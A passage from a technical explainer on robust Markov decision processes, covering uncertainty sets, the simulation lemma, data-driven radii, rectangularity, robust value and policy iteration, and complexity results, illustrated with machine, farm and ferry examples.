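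Another family, the Lp norms, raises each absolute difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the pth root. Setting p = 1 gives L1, p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance (L2), and as p grows the result approaches the largest single difference (L∞). *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Norms* (Clavier, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats a class of such norms at once.

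Suppose a robot in cell 5 of a corridor tries to move to cell 6. In the nominal MDP it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. The table gives the highest probability of each of three outcomes under any distribution in a ball of radius 0.1, with Wasserstein distance measured in cells.

| Distance | Stays in cell 5 (nominal 0.1) | Slips back to cell 4 (nominal 0) | Lands in cell 50 (nominal 0) |
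|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chi-squared | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, but the zeros would stay zero at any radius. Total variation and L2 count a jump of 44 cells the same as a slip of one cell. Wasserstein distance allows both, but the jump can have only a tiny probability.

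Whether a ball should exclude new transitions depends on why their nominal probability is zero. If physics rules a transition out, letting the adversary use it only makes the policy overly cautious. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) therefore adds an explicit constraint to its L1 balls that limits every alternative to transitions the nominal MDP allows. If the transition has simply not been observed yet, excluding it removes the failure the operator should worry about. One remedy is to give the unseen transition a small nominal probability. With a nominal probability of 0.01, a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.15 includes alternatives in which the transition has probability 0.1.

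Swapping P and P° in the Kullback–Leibler formula also removes the exclusion. For the machine with a nominal p of 0, the swapped divergence is −log(1 − p), which is 0.105 at p = 0.1. Multiplying by 29 trials gives 3.06, and e^(−3.06) = 0.047 is the chance of seeing no drops in those trials if p is 0.1. So a ball in the swapped divergence contains the MDPs under which the data would not be too improbable.

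Wasserstein distance is most useful when the simulator is deterministic. If the simulated cart always stops at 0 and the real one at 0.01, the Wasserstein distance between these outcomes is 0.01, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A total variation ball large enough to include the real cart therefore includes every other MDP as well. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason to prefer Wasserstein distance when two distributions have no outcome in common.

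### One budget or many

A separate radius for each state and action lets every error reach its limit at once. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with a single radius for all the transition probabilities together, which gives the adversary one budget to divide among states and actions. They picture the set allowed by the single radius as a ball, and the set allowed by separate radii as the box around it. A circle fills 79% of its square, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box. The rest of the box lies towards the corners, where many errors are large together, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely.

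That is right if the errors are independent, but worn bearings can make many transitions worse at once, and then the real MDP may be in a corner. The volume comparison also doesn't measure how much return is lost at the corners. Petrik's farm example gives a better idea of that loss. When each of the five actions in a state can have an L1 error of 0.05, the robust policy has a worst-case return of −$27. When the five actions share a total error of 0.05, the robust policy has a worst-case return of $3,942 and also earns slightly more under the nominal model ($7,306 instead of $7,125). If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the adversary can still put all the error on that action, so the gain comes from randomising, which forces the adversary to spread the error.

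The definition by Kumar and colleagues requires a radius small enough that every point in the ball is a valid set of probabilities. No positive radius meets that condition when a nominal probability is 0, as in the machine example.

### Sets of physical parameters

Errors often have a few physical causes. For a simulated robot, Xu and colleagues list mass, friction, sensor noise and terrain. A modeller can therefore define the set of MDPs by varying those parameters and using the simulator to convert each setting into transition probabilities. The set can include large changes in many transitions at once if one cause explains them all, but it excludes any error that the simulator cannot represent.

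Sharing parameters also makes better use of data. Suppose ten identical machines have each run fast 29 times without a drop. Each machine's own trials give a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.1, which makes slow the robust choice. Pooling all 290 trials lowers the bound to about 0.01, and fast then returns at least 9.15. The pooled bound is wrong if the machines are not identical. In the experiments of *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), exploiting shared parameters consistently gave better policies and stronger guarantees from the same data at the same confidence.

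*SPiDR* (2025) bounds the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real transitions by measuring how widely the simulated next states spread when the simulator's parameters vary. With high probability, the distance is at most a constant times this spread, plus a term for mismatch that no parameter setting can remove and some corrections for finite samples. The spread is easy to compute, but the size of the mismatch term can't be determined from the simulator alone.

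### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns a distance between MDPs into a limit on the difference in return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original version in 2002, in work on exploration. Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest difference in expected reward and ρ the largest L1 gap in transition probabilities. Then, for every policy and starting state, the two returns differ by at most

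ε/(1 − γ) + γρ/(2(1 − γ)²).

The proof starts from the one-step recursion, which already gave the value of fast. Let V(s) be the value of state s under some policy in the first MDP, r(s) the expected reward there and P(x | s) the probability that the next state is x. Then

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(x | s) V(x),

where the sum runs over next states x. The second MDP has the same recursion with V′, r′ and P′. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P′(x | s) V(x), gives

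V(s) − V′(s) = [r(s) − r′(s)] + γ Σ [P(x | s) − P′(x | s)] V(x) + γ Σ P′(x | s) [V(x) − V′(x)].

The difference in rewards is at most ε. In the middle sum, turning P′ into P means moving a probability mass of at most ρ/2, and values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the sum is at most ρ/(2(1 − γ)). The last sum is an average of value gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest gap in any state, Δ. Therefore

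Δ ≤ ε + γρ/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps that matter, and the transition term contains its square. One factor arises because an error can occur at every step, and the other because a single wrong transition can eliminate all the reward the policy would have received afterwards. The reward term has only one factor because a wrong reward affects the return only through the step where it occurs.

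For fast in the machine example, ε is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.9 × 0.2/(2 × 0.01) = 9. The actual difference in return between p = 0 and p = 0.1 is 4.74. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so a bound of 9 rules out very little. At γ = 0.99 the bound would be 990, while the highest possible return is 100.

### Why the classical bound overshoots

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute the bound's looseness to how the recursion adds up errors. At every step, it counts another ρ/2 of probability as misplaced, even after all the probability has been misplaced. The same reasoning bounds the L1 distance between the two MDPs' state distributions after t steps by tρ. With ρ = 0.2, this bound is 4 after twenty steps, although the L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2.

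They instead track the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum, over outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and equals one minus the total variation distance. Both processes start in the same state, so the overlap begins at 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ρ/2 of the probability mass the two processes still share moves in the same way, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ρ/2)^t. For ρ = 0.2, it is still at least 0.12 after twenty steps.

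On the overlapping mass, the rewards in the two MDPs differ by at most ε. On the rest they differ by at most 1, because the worst that can happen is that one process earns the maximum and the other nothing. The expected difference at step t is thus at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ρ/2)^t. Discounting and adding over all steps gives

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ρ/2)).

For the machine, this bound is 10 − 1/0.19 = 4.74, which equals the loss in return under fast. To show that the bound cannot be improved, Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state MDPs. The process stays forever in a state with reward 1 in one MDP, but has some chance at each step of moving to a state with reward 0 in the other. The machine under fast is such a pair. If fast also gave a reward of 0.8 instead of 1 at p = 0.1, the bound and the loss would both be 5.79.

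| p | L1 gap from p = 0 | Classical bound | Tight bound and actual loss of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 9 | 4.74 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 45 | 8.18 |

The two bounds nearly agree for small gaps because the classical bound is the best linear approximation to the tight bound near zero. In the tight bound, a transition error acts like a lower discount factor. An error of 0.1 per step lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.81 and shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 5.26.

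The tight bound is still large over long horizons. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, it is 90.8 out of a maximum return of 100, and a leaking machine loses that much. Without discounting, the tight bound over 100 steps is 90 out of 100, compared with 495 for the classical bound. A smaller bound would require more information about the MDPs or the policy, because some pairs of MDPs that are 90% alike at every step differ by nearly the whole return.

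### Using more than the largest gap

How much the return changes depends on the policy. Slow never uses the transition that changed, so it returns 7 at both values of p. Applying the lemma only to the actions a policy takes therefore gives a bound of 0 for slow.

Luo and colleagues object that the largest gap is hard to measure because it covers every state and action. Their alternative bound uses the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on the data, plus a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The average divergence is what model learning minimises, but the bound is still loose. At γ = 0.9, even for the data-collecting policy, it exceeds the maximum return of 10 once the average divergence passes about 0.006. It also keeps the squared horizon, which Luo and colleagues say is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

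Smooth values tighten the bound more. If the value of a state changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the middle sum in the recursion is at most L times the Wasserstein distance W, and the bound becomes γLW/(1 − γ), with a single horizon factor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. If a cart's value changes by at most 2 per metre and its simulated position is always 0.01 metres off, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.18. The total variation distance here is 1, and the tight bound from the overlap argument is 9. Near a ledge, where the value drops from 5 to 0 within a centimetre, L is 500 and the smoothness bound rises to 45.

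### Acting on the wrong model

The lemma compares one policy in two MDPs. A modeller usually wants to know something else, namely how much return is lost by using the policy that is optimal in the model. Let M be the real MDP and M′ the model, with optimal policies π and π′, and let B be a limit on how much any policy's return differs between them. The loss splits into three brackets:

R(π, M) − R(π′, M) = [R(π, M) − R(π, M′)] + [R(π, M′) − R(π′, M′)] + [R(π′, M′) − R(π′, M)]

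The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π′ is the best policy in M′. Each outer bracket compares one policy's returns in the two MDPs, so it is at most B, and the loss is at most 2B. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) applies the same argument to a restricted class of policies, which works as long as each policy is the best in that class for its own MDP.

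If the operator models the machine with p = 0 and the real p is 0.1, the loss is only 1.74, while 2B is 9.47. Slow returns 7 in both MDPs, so the first bracket is 0. The second is 7 − 10 = −3, because fast returns 10 in the model. The third is 4.74, the amount by which the model's return for fast is too high. The loss is much closer to 2B when the model's return is too low for the good policy and too high for the bad one. Suppose the operator must pick one of two machines to run on fast, and p is 0.001 for both in the model. If p is really 0 for one and 0.002 for the other, picking the wrong machine loses 0.177, and 2B is 0.178.

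A similar argument limits how much robust planning can improve the worst case. Suppose no policy's return anywhere in the uncertainty set differs from its nominal return by more than B. Then the worst-case return of the nominally optimal policy is at most B below the best nominal return. No policy's worst-case return can exceed the best nominal return, because the nominal MDP is in the set. Switching to the robust policy therefore raises the worst-case return by at most B. If p is known to be at most 0.001, B is 0.089, so robust planning is hardly worth the extra effort.

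### Returns move smoothly and policies jump

Grand-Clément proves that a policy's return is continuous in the transition probabilities. The return over a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in finitely many probabilities, so it is continuous. The total discounted reward after those steps approaches zero as the number of steps grows. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, everything after step 50 adds at most about 0.05.

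The best attainable return is continuous too, since if no policy's return changes by more than B, neither does the highest one. On the machine, it falls from 10 at p = 0 to 7 at p = 1/21 (about 0.048) and stays at 7 above that. The optimal policy, however, switches abruptly at 1/21 from always fast to always slow. Near the threshold, choosing the wrong policy makes little difference. Always fast returns 7.03 at p = 0.047 and 6.98 at p = 0.048, so an operator who chooses wrongly loses about 0.03 at the first value and 0.02 at the second.

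The jump therefore barely changes the return, but it completely changes what happens to the machine. The optimal policy leaves the machine Down within 50 steps with 91% probability at p = 0.047, and never does at p = 0.048. Two nearly identical MDPs can thus have optimal policies that behave very differently. This matters to anyone who cares about something the reward doesn't measure, because a small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Robust policies jump in the same way as the radius grows.

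### A radius from data

If the nominal probabilities are observed frequencies, statistics can supply a radius. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard formula for the L1 distance. With S states, A actions and n observations of a given state and action, the radius is

√( (2/n) log( SA·2^S / δ ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities then lie within the radius for every state and action at once. The factor SA is needed because the bound must hold for all SA state-action pairs together, and the factor 2^S because it must cover every possible set of next states.

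Petrik works through a case with a single state and action, three next states worth 10, 5 and −1, and a confidence level of 80%. Eleven observations lead to the three states 4, 6 and 1 times, which gives an estimated value of 6.3. The radius is √((2/11) log(8/0.2)), or about 0.8, so the adversary can move a probability mass of 0.4. It takes all the mass from the best outcome and a little from the next, puts it on the worst, and brings the value down to 2.1. (Petrik calls 6.3 the true value, but the true probabilities in the example, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, give 5.3.)

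So the guarantee is valid but loses more than half the value. The formula is just as loose on the machine. After 29 trials of fast without a drop, it gives an L1 radius of 0.55 at 95% confidence, even if fast in Up is the only uncertain transition. That radius allows p up to 0.27, while the exact calculation for a yes-or-no outcome allows only about 0.1. Bringing this upper limit below 1/21, where fast becomes the robust choice, takes about 970 trials without a drop with the formula and 62 with the exact calculation. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds such exact intervals for each transition separately. It also finds that drawing a box around an L1 ball always gives a looser set than building the box directly from the intervals.

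The number of observations needed for each state and action grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because of the 2^S inside the logarithm. For the pest model, with 51 states and 5 actions, a radius of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 35,000 observations of each of the 255 state-action pairs. No farm will ever collect that much data, so a radius that small must be justified by other knowledge, such as a biological model of how pests multiply.

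### Bayesian sets, and sets that need not contain the truth

A Bayesian modeller starts with a prior over the transition probabilities, updates it on the data, and picks the smallest ball around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russell call this a Bayesian credible region. It can be much smaller than the standard ball if the prior is informative, but with an uninformative prior it may be no smaller. In Petrik's example with eleven observations, the radius is again 0.8 and the bound again 2.1.

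The larger gain comes from requiring a safe bound only for the policy that will run. A ball that contains the true probabilities gives a safe bound for every policy and every possible list of next-state values, which is more than a modeller needs. A safe bound for one policy requires only that the lowest expected next-state value in the set not exceed the true one. If the next-state values are fixed and the true expected value is at least g with the required probability, any set that contains a distribution with an expected value of g or less will do. In principle a single distribution is enough, and it need not be close to the true one. In the example with eleven observations, this approach raises the bound from 2.1 to 5.8. The true value is 5.3, so the bound fails here, as an 80% guarantee may do in one case out of five.

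In a full MDP, the next-state values and the set now depend on each other, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, updates them in turn. It builds a set that is safe for a list of values, solves the robust problem, adds the resulting values to the list, and repeats until the set is safe for the values it produces. The algorithm may never stop, in which case it can use credible regions instead.

The tests used 95% confidence. In a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, averaged over 200 simulated datasets, RSVF gave a bound above the true value about 5% of the time, as intended. The standard and credible sets never did, so they were too cautious. In RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, credible regions improved only slightly on the standard sets, and RSVF improved on both by a wide margin. RSVF's bounds never exceeded the true value there, so they were still more cautious than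 necessary. An RSVF set supports a guarantee only for the policy it was built for, so changing the policy requires a new set. The guarantee also holds only as far as the prior is right.

### Too small and too large

Petrik computed pest-control policies for three sizes of L1 error and evaluated each policy under all three sizes. The figures differ slightly from those in his main example.

| Error the policy was designed for | Return with no error | Return with error 0.05 | Return with error 0.4 |
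|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,850 | −$6,725 | −$60,171 |
| 0.05 | $7,408 | −$25 | −$46,256 |
| 0.4 | −$622 | −$2,485 | −$31,613 |

A radius of 0 is best only if the model is perfect. The policy designed for an error of 0.4 loses money even when the model is perfect, and at an error of 0.05 it does worse than the policy designed for 0.05. A larger radius is therefore not always safer, because guarding against large errors that may not occur can lower the return when the actual error is small.

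If the radius is too small, the guarantee is also false. An operator who allows for p up to 0.04 picks fast and expects a return of at least 7.35, but gets only 5.26 if p is really 0.1. A radius that is too large keeps the guarantee true but leads to a poor choice. An operator who allows for p up to 0.1 picks slow and gets a return of 7, although fast would return 9.17 if p is really 0.01.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) describes the same trade-off for MDPs with very general state spaces. At a fixed sample size, a smaller radius gives a tighter limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one, but less confidence that the limit holds. With enough data, the limit can be both tight and held with high confidence, and the paper derives a sample size and radius that achieve a chosen shortfall and confidence level.

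## How is the worst-case return computed?

The machine has one unknown probability and two policies worth comparing, so a short table was enough to find its worst case. Petrik's pest-control model has 51 states and 5 actions. It has 5⁵¹ (about 4 × 10³⁵) policies that fix one action per state, and infinitely many MDPs under which to evaluate each policy, which is too many to check one by one. Whether there is a faster method depends mainly on whether the transition probabilities in different states can vary independently.

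### Sets with independent parts

An uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair if every state s and action a has its own set of possible next-state distributions, U(s, a), and the uncertainty set contains every combination of choices from these sets. It is rectangular by state if every state has its own set U(s), whose members each give the next-state distributions for all actions in that state, and the uncertainty set again contains every combination. Errors in the transition probabilities for two actions in the same state may then depend on each other, but errors for different states may not. These sets are called rectangular because any horizontal position in a rectangle can be combined with any vertical one.

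Grand-Clément gives a simple test for rectangularity by state. One can build a third MDP from any two in the set by copying the transition probabilities of some states from one and those of the remaining states from the other. The set is rectangular by state if every MDP built this way belongs to it.

The machine's set is rectangular both by state-action pair and by state. The set for Petrik's farm is rectangular by state-action pair when each action has its own error limit, and only by state when the five actions in a state share one limit. The button set is rectangular by state, because the player presses both buttons in the same state, but not by state-action pair. If the unknown friction of a floor affects a robot's movements in every state, the set is usually not rectangular in either sense.

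### One state at a time

For a fixed policy, finding the worst case amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which nature chooses the actions. Grand-Clément calls this the adversarial MDP. It has the same states as the original, its actions in state s are the members of U(s), and its reward is the policy's expected reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the choice of action in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, and rectangularity gives nature's choices the same independence.

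The same reasoning gives an equation for the best worst-case values. For a set that is rectangular by state-action pair, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · ( min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(x) V(x) ) ],

where the sum runs over next states x. To get the worst-case values of one given policy, replace the maximum by the average over the actions that the policy takes in s. If the set is rectangular only by state, nature chooses for all the actions together, and the equation becomes

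V(s) = max over π of ( min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(x | a) V(x) ] ),

where π is a probability distribution over the actions in s, and the outer sum runs over these actions.

Each equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two lists of values differ by at most Δ in any state. If both are put into the right-hand side, the expected next-state values also differ by at most Δ. Taking a minimum or a maximum can't widen this gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γΔ. Repeating the step therefore brings any two starting lists together, at the same rate as in an ordinary MDP.

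### Moving probability to the worst state

The remaining step is to compute the inner minimum. For a total variation ball, this means moving probability from the best next states to the worst until the radius is used up, as in Petrik's example with eleven observations. No other change within the ball lowers the expected value more, because moving a small mass m from state x to state y lowers it by m(V(x) − V(y)).

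Suppose four next states have values 8, 6, 3 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The expected value is 5. With a radius of 0.2, the worst case moves all 0.1 of the probability from the state worth 8, and another 0.1 from the state worth 6, to the state worth 0. The expected value falls by 0.8 + 0.6, to 3.6. If the set excludes transitions with zero nominal probability, the 0.2 moves to the state worth 3 instead, and the expected value falls only to 4.2.

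This takes little more than sorting the states by value, so a robust update is only slightly slower than an ordinary one. The order can change as the values change, so the worst-case transition probabilities may differ from one update to the next. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) also gave fast methods for Euclidean and Kullback–Leibler balls.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration starts with any list of values, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, and repeats this with the result. In the machine example, Down always has value 0, and the worst distribution after fast gives Down a probability of 0.1. If V is the current value of Up, the score is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V = 1 + 0.81V for fast and 0.7 + 0.9V for slow. Each iteration replaces V with the larger score.

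| Sweep | Fast | Slow | New value of Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.810 | 1.600 | 1.810 |
| 3 | 2.466 | 2.329 | 2.466 |
| 4 | 2.998 | 2.919 | 2.998 |
| 5 | 3.428 | 3.398 | 3.428 |
| 6 | 3.777 | 3.785 | 3.785 |
| 7 | 4.066 | 4.107 | 4.107 |
| Limit | 6.670 | 7.000 | 7.000 |

If V starts at zero, its value after k sweeps is the best worst-case return over k steps. With five steps or fewer to go, a breakdown loses little future reward, so the extra 0.3 from fast is worth the risk. Slow is the better choice once V exceeds 0.3/0.09, or about 3.33. From the sixth sweep on, the gap between V and 7 shrinks by a tenth with each sweep.

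If an operator stopped after four sweeps and took the action that looked best, they would choose fast and get a worst-case return of 5.26. After five sweeps they would correctly choose slow, although the computed value would still be less than half its final value of 7. Grand-Clément gives a safe stopping rule. If another sweep would change no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the current values are within ε of the solution, and the policy that looks best under them has a worst-case return within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best. For ε = 0.01, the computation for the machine meets this condition after 61 sweeps, and the general bound is 70. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 922, because a longer horizon needs more sweeps.

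### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Suppose the first policy is always fast, whose worst-case value is 5.26. Going slow for one step and fast afterwards is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.44 in the worst case, which is more, so the policy switches to always slow. That policy has a worst-case value of 7. Going fast for one step and slow afterwards is worth only 6.67, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer after two rounds.

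Each round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration, because evaluating a policy means solving nature's MDP in full. Grand-Clément therefore expects policy iteration to need much more computation on robust problems, though not on the machine, where nature's problem is trivial. He guarantees that a round, like a sweep, multiplies the error by at most γ.

Both methods also work for convex sets that are rectangular only by state, but each update then requires solving a small max-min problem in each state instead of comparing one number per action.

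### When the best policy tosses a coin or remembers

How complicated a policy has to be depends on the set. Grand-Clément proves the following for closed sets.

| Uncertainty set | What a best policy may need |
|---|---|
| Rectangular by state-action pair | one fixed action per state |
| Rectangular by state, convex | fixed probabilities for the actions in each state |
| Rectangular by state, not convex | memory of what has happened |
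| Neither | memory, and knowledge of where the process starts |

With rectangularity by state-action pair, every action has its own worst-case score, as in the table of sweeps. The score of a mixture of actions is the average of these scores, which never exceeds the largest, so choosing at random can't improve on the best single action. With rectangularity by state, the same transition probabilities may not be the worst for every action, so a mixture can have a higher worst-case score than any single action.

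The two buttons, only one of which leads to a reward, show both mixing and memory at work. If a policy presses left with the same probability x at every visit, its return is 4.74x in the MDP where left is good and 4.74(1 − x) in the other. The lower of the two is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 2.37. The policy that tosses a coin once and then keeps to the good button earns on average

0.9 × 1/2 + (0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29

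in either MDP. No policy can guarantee more. If the two MDPs were equally likely, the first press would succeed half the time whatever the player did, and the later presses already succeed every time.

Robust value iteration on this set converges to 2.37. The Bellman equation takes a new minimum at every visit, as if nature could choose again which button is good, so value iteration finds only the best memoryless policy.

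Making the set convex removes the benefit of memory. Suppose left leads to the good state with an unknown probability p anywhere between 0 and 1, and right does so with probability 1 − p. Nature can now choose p = 1/2, so every press succeeds half the time and the player learns nothing useful from past presses. The best guarantee is then 2.37, which is 1.92 lower than it was before the mixtures of the two MDPs were added to the set.

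If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, the problem is like chess, where the players take turns and see every move, so neither gains by being unpredictable. If it is rectangular only by state, the problem is more like rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random. The best probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can approximate them but can't write them as fractions. In an example by Grand-Clément with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the best policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

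Without rectangularity, the best policy can depend even on the starting state. In another of his examples, simplified here, only the first reward counts and a single unknown p between 0 and 1 affects two states. In state A the player earns 1 − p on average. In state B the player may decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability p or lose 1 otherwise. A player who is certain to start in B should decline, because p could be 0. If A and B are equally likely starts, accepting the bet half the time guarantees an average of 0.25, while always accepting or always declining guarantees only 0. Accepting helps because the bet's average return rises with p, while the return in A falls.

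### Why linked probabilities are hard

Without rectangularity, evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, even if the set is convex. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that turns a classic puzzle into a question about worst-case return. The puzzle is to decide, given n towns and a list of one-way roads, whether there is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

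The puzzle becomes a Markov decision process in which each town is a state and a traveller gets a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. There is only one action, so there is no policy to choose. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that use only the listed roads and for which the probabilities of moving to each town from all the towns add up to 1. Any mixture of two members also meets these conditions, so the set is convex.

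Nature lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home. But the condition on arrivals makes the traveller visit all the towns within reach equally often in the long run, so the average time between visits home is at most n steps. For a given average, the discounted return is lowest when the time between visits is always the same. So the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that value only if the traveller comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires a round trip through all the towns. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91 if such a trip exists. If the roads only join the towns in two separate pairs, the traveller is home every second step, and the return is 5.26.

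An algorithm that quickly evaluated the worst case over any convex set would therefore also quickly solve the puzzle and every other problem in NP. The problem is hard because the condition on arrivals links the probabilities in all the towns. Without that condition, the set would be rectangular and nature's problem would be easy. For example, if roads joined every pair of towns, nature would then send the traveller back and forth between two other towns forever, for a return of 1.

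Although the problem is hard in general without rectangularity, it may still be tractable for some non-rectangular sets. But a general-purpose method for such sets can't rely on the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which a Bellman equation gives a policy's worst-case return whatever the rewards are. The exceptions are sets that become rectangular when all mixtures of their members are added.

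### Exact answers

Value iteration can get arbitrarily close to the solution but may never reach it. Complexity theorists instead study the threshold problem of deciding whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least a given number κ. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, settles much of this for polytopes, which are bounded sets described by linear inequalities. Interval bounds on each probability give a polytope, and so do L1 balls. Earlier results covered sets given as a list of corners, but modellers usually use inequalities, and a few inequalities can define a shape with a huge number of corners.

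For polytopes that are rectangular by state-action pair, evaluating a policy is in P, meaning that an algorithm can do it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the input. The threshold problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the proposed solution is a policy with one fixed action per state, which has a short description, and evaluating it shows whether it reaches κ. Polynomial-time evaluation also implies that robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

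For polytopes that are rectangular only by state, Pérez places the threshold problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, though possibly in far more than polynomial time. The simple check no longer works directly because the best policy may need irrational probabilities such as √3 − 1. Pérez instead expresses the problem as a statement about real numbers, for which general decision procedures exist.

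It is not known whether the threshold problem can be solved in polynomial time when the discount factor is part of the input. Policy iteration already takes polynomial time at a fixed discount factor, so the open question concerns discount factors ever closer to 1. An answer could also bear on parity games, in which two players move a token forever around a graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always determine the winner is a long-standing open question. Pérez shows how to convert any parity game into a robust MDP and a threshold, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time. The same paper also reduces the computation of bisimulation metrics to a robust MDP.

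None of this seriously hinders someone who wants the machine's return to two decimal places at γ = 0.9. In practice, links between states matter far more than the difference between approximate and exact answers.

### Errors that share a cause

Rectangular sets make computation easier by leaving out links between states, but this can make the worst-case return too low. Suppose a ferry alternates between eastward and westward crossings, starting eastward, and earns 1 for each crossing that is on time. A crossing is on time with probability 0.9 when the wind is behind the ferry and 0.5 when the wind is against it. The wind always blows from the same direction, either west or east, but the operator doesn't know which. The return is 7.11 with a west wind and 6.89 with an east wind, so the worst case is 6.89.

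The smallest rectangular set that contains both cases also contains an impossible one, in which the ferry has a headwind in both directions. The ferry's return in that case is 0.5/0.1 = 5. This is a valid lower bound, because enlarging a set can't raise the worst case, but it can lead to the wrong choice. If a bus over a bridge earns a guaranteed 0.6 per trip and so returns 6, an operator who relies on the rectangular set picks the bus and gives up at least 0.89.

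Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to reduce this over-caution without losing the fast algorithms. They assume that a few underlying factors drive all the transitions. Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain distribution over next states, and the transition probabilities are known mixtures of the factors:

P(x | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(x).

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are fixed, and nature chooses each factor independently from its own set. A change in one factor therefore affects every state-action pair where that factor has nonzero weight. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that a best policy again needs only one fixed action per state, and they find it with a form of value iteration. In two numerical examples, their policies had higher nominal returns and did better in simulations than robust policies for a set that was rectangular by state.

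Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that the links in this model don't affect a policy's worst-case return if the rewards don't depend on the next state, as Goyal and Grand-Clement assume. The worst-case return over the factor set then equals the one over the smallest rectangular set containing it. For example, suppose that under a "stress" factor the machine drops to Down with a probability of up to 0.2, while the other factor always leaves it in Up. If fast gives the stress factor a weight of 0.5 and slow a weight of 0.1, fast can drop the machine with probability up to 0.1 and slow with probability up to 0.02. The worst-case returns are 5.26 for fast and 5.93 for slow. Neither return would change if the two probabilities varied independently, because more stress is bad for both actions. A link can raise the worst-case return only if a change that does harm in one place also helps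 in another, as a change in the wind does for the ferry.

So the better results in those examples must come from using a smaller set, not from the links themselves. Factor models are still useful, since thinking in terms of factors may lead a modeller to a smaller set. But the case for them as a way to avoid rectangularity is weaker.

Another kind of uncertainty set, nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", allows only a limited number of departures from the nominal model. Suppose a job must pass ten stages, each of which nominally never fails but could fail with probability 0.1. A rectangular set allows all ten stages to depart from the nominal model, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If at most two stages can depart, it is 0.9², or 81%. A good policy may then have to count the departures, since after two of them the remaining stages cannot fail. If the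 number of steps is fixed and the decision maker can observe the departures, adding the count to the state makes such problems manageable.

### Nature choosing once or at every step

The wind in the ferry example is steady, but it could also turn between crossings. Grand-Clément works out how much the worst-case return falls if nature may choose a new member of the set at every step. The answer depends on what nature observes before each choice.

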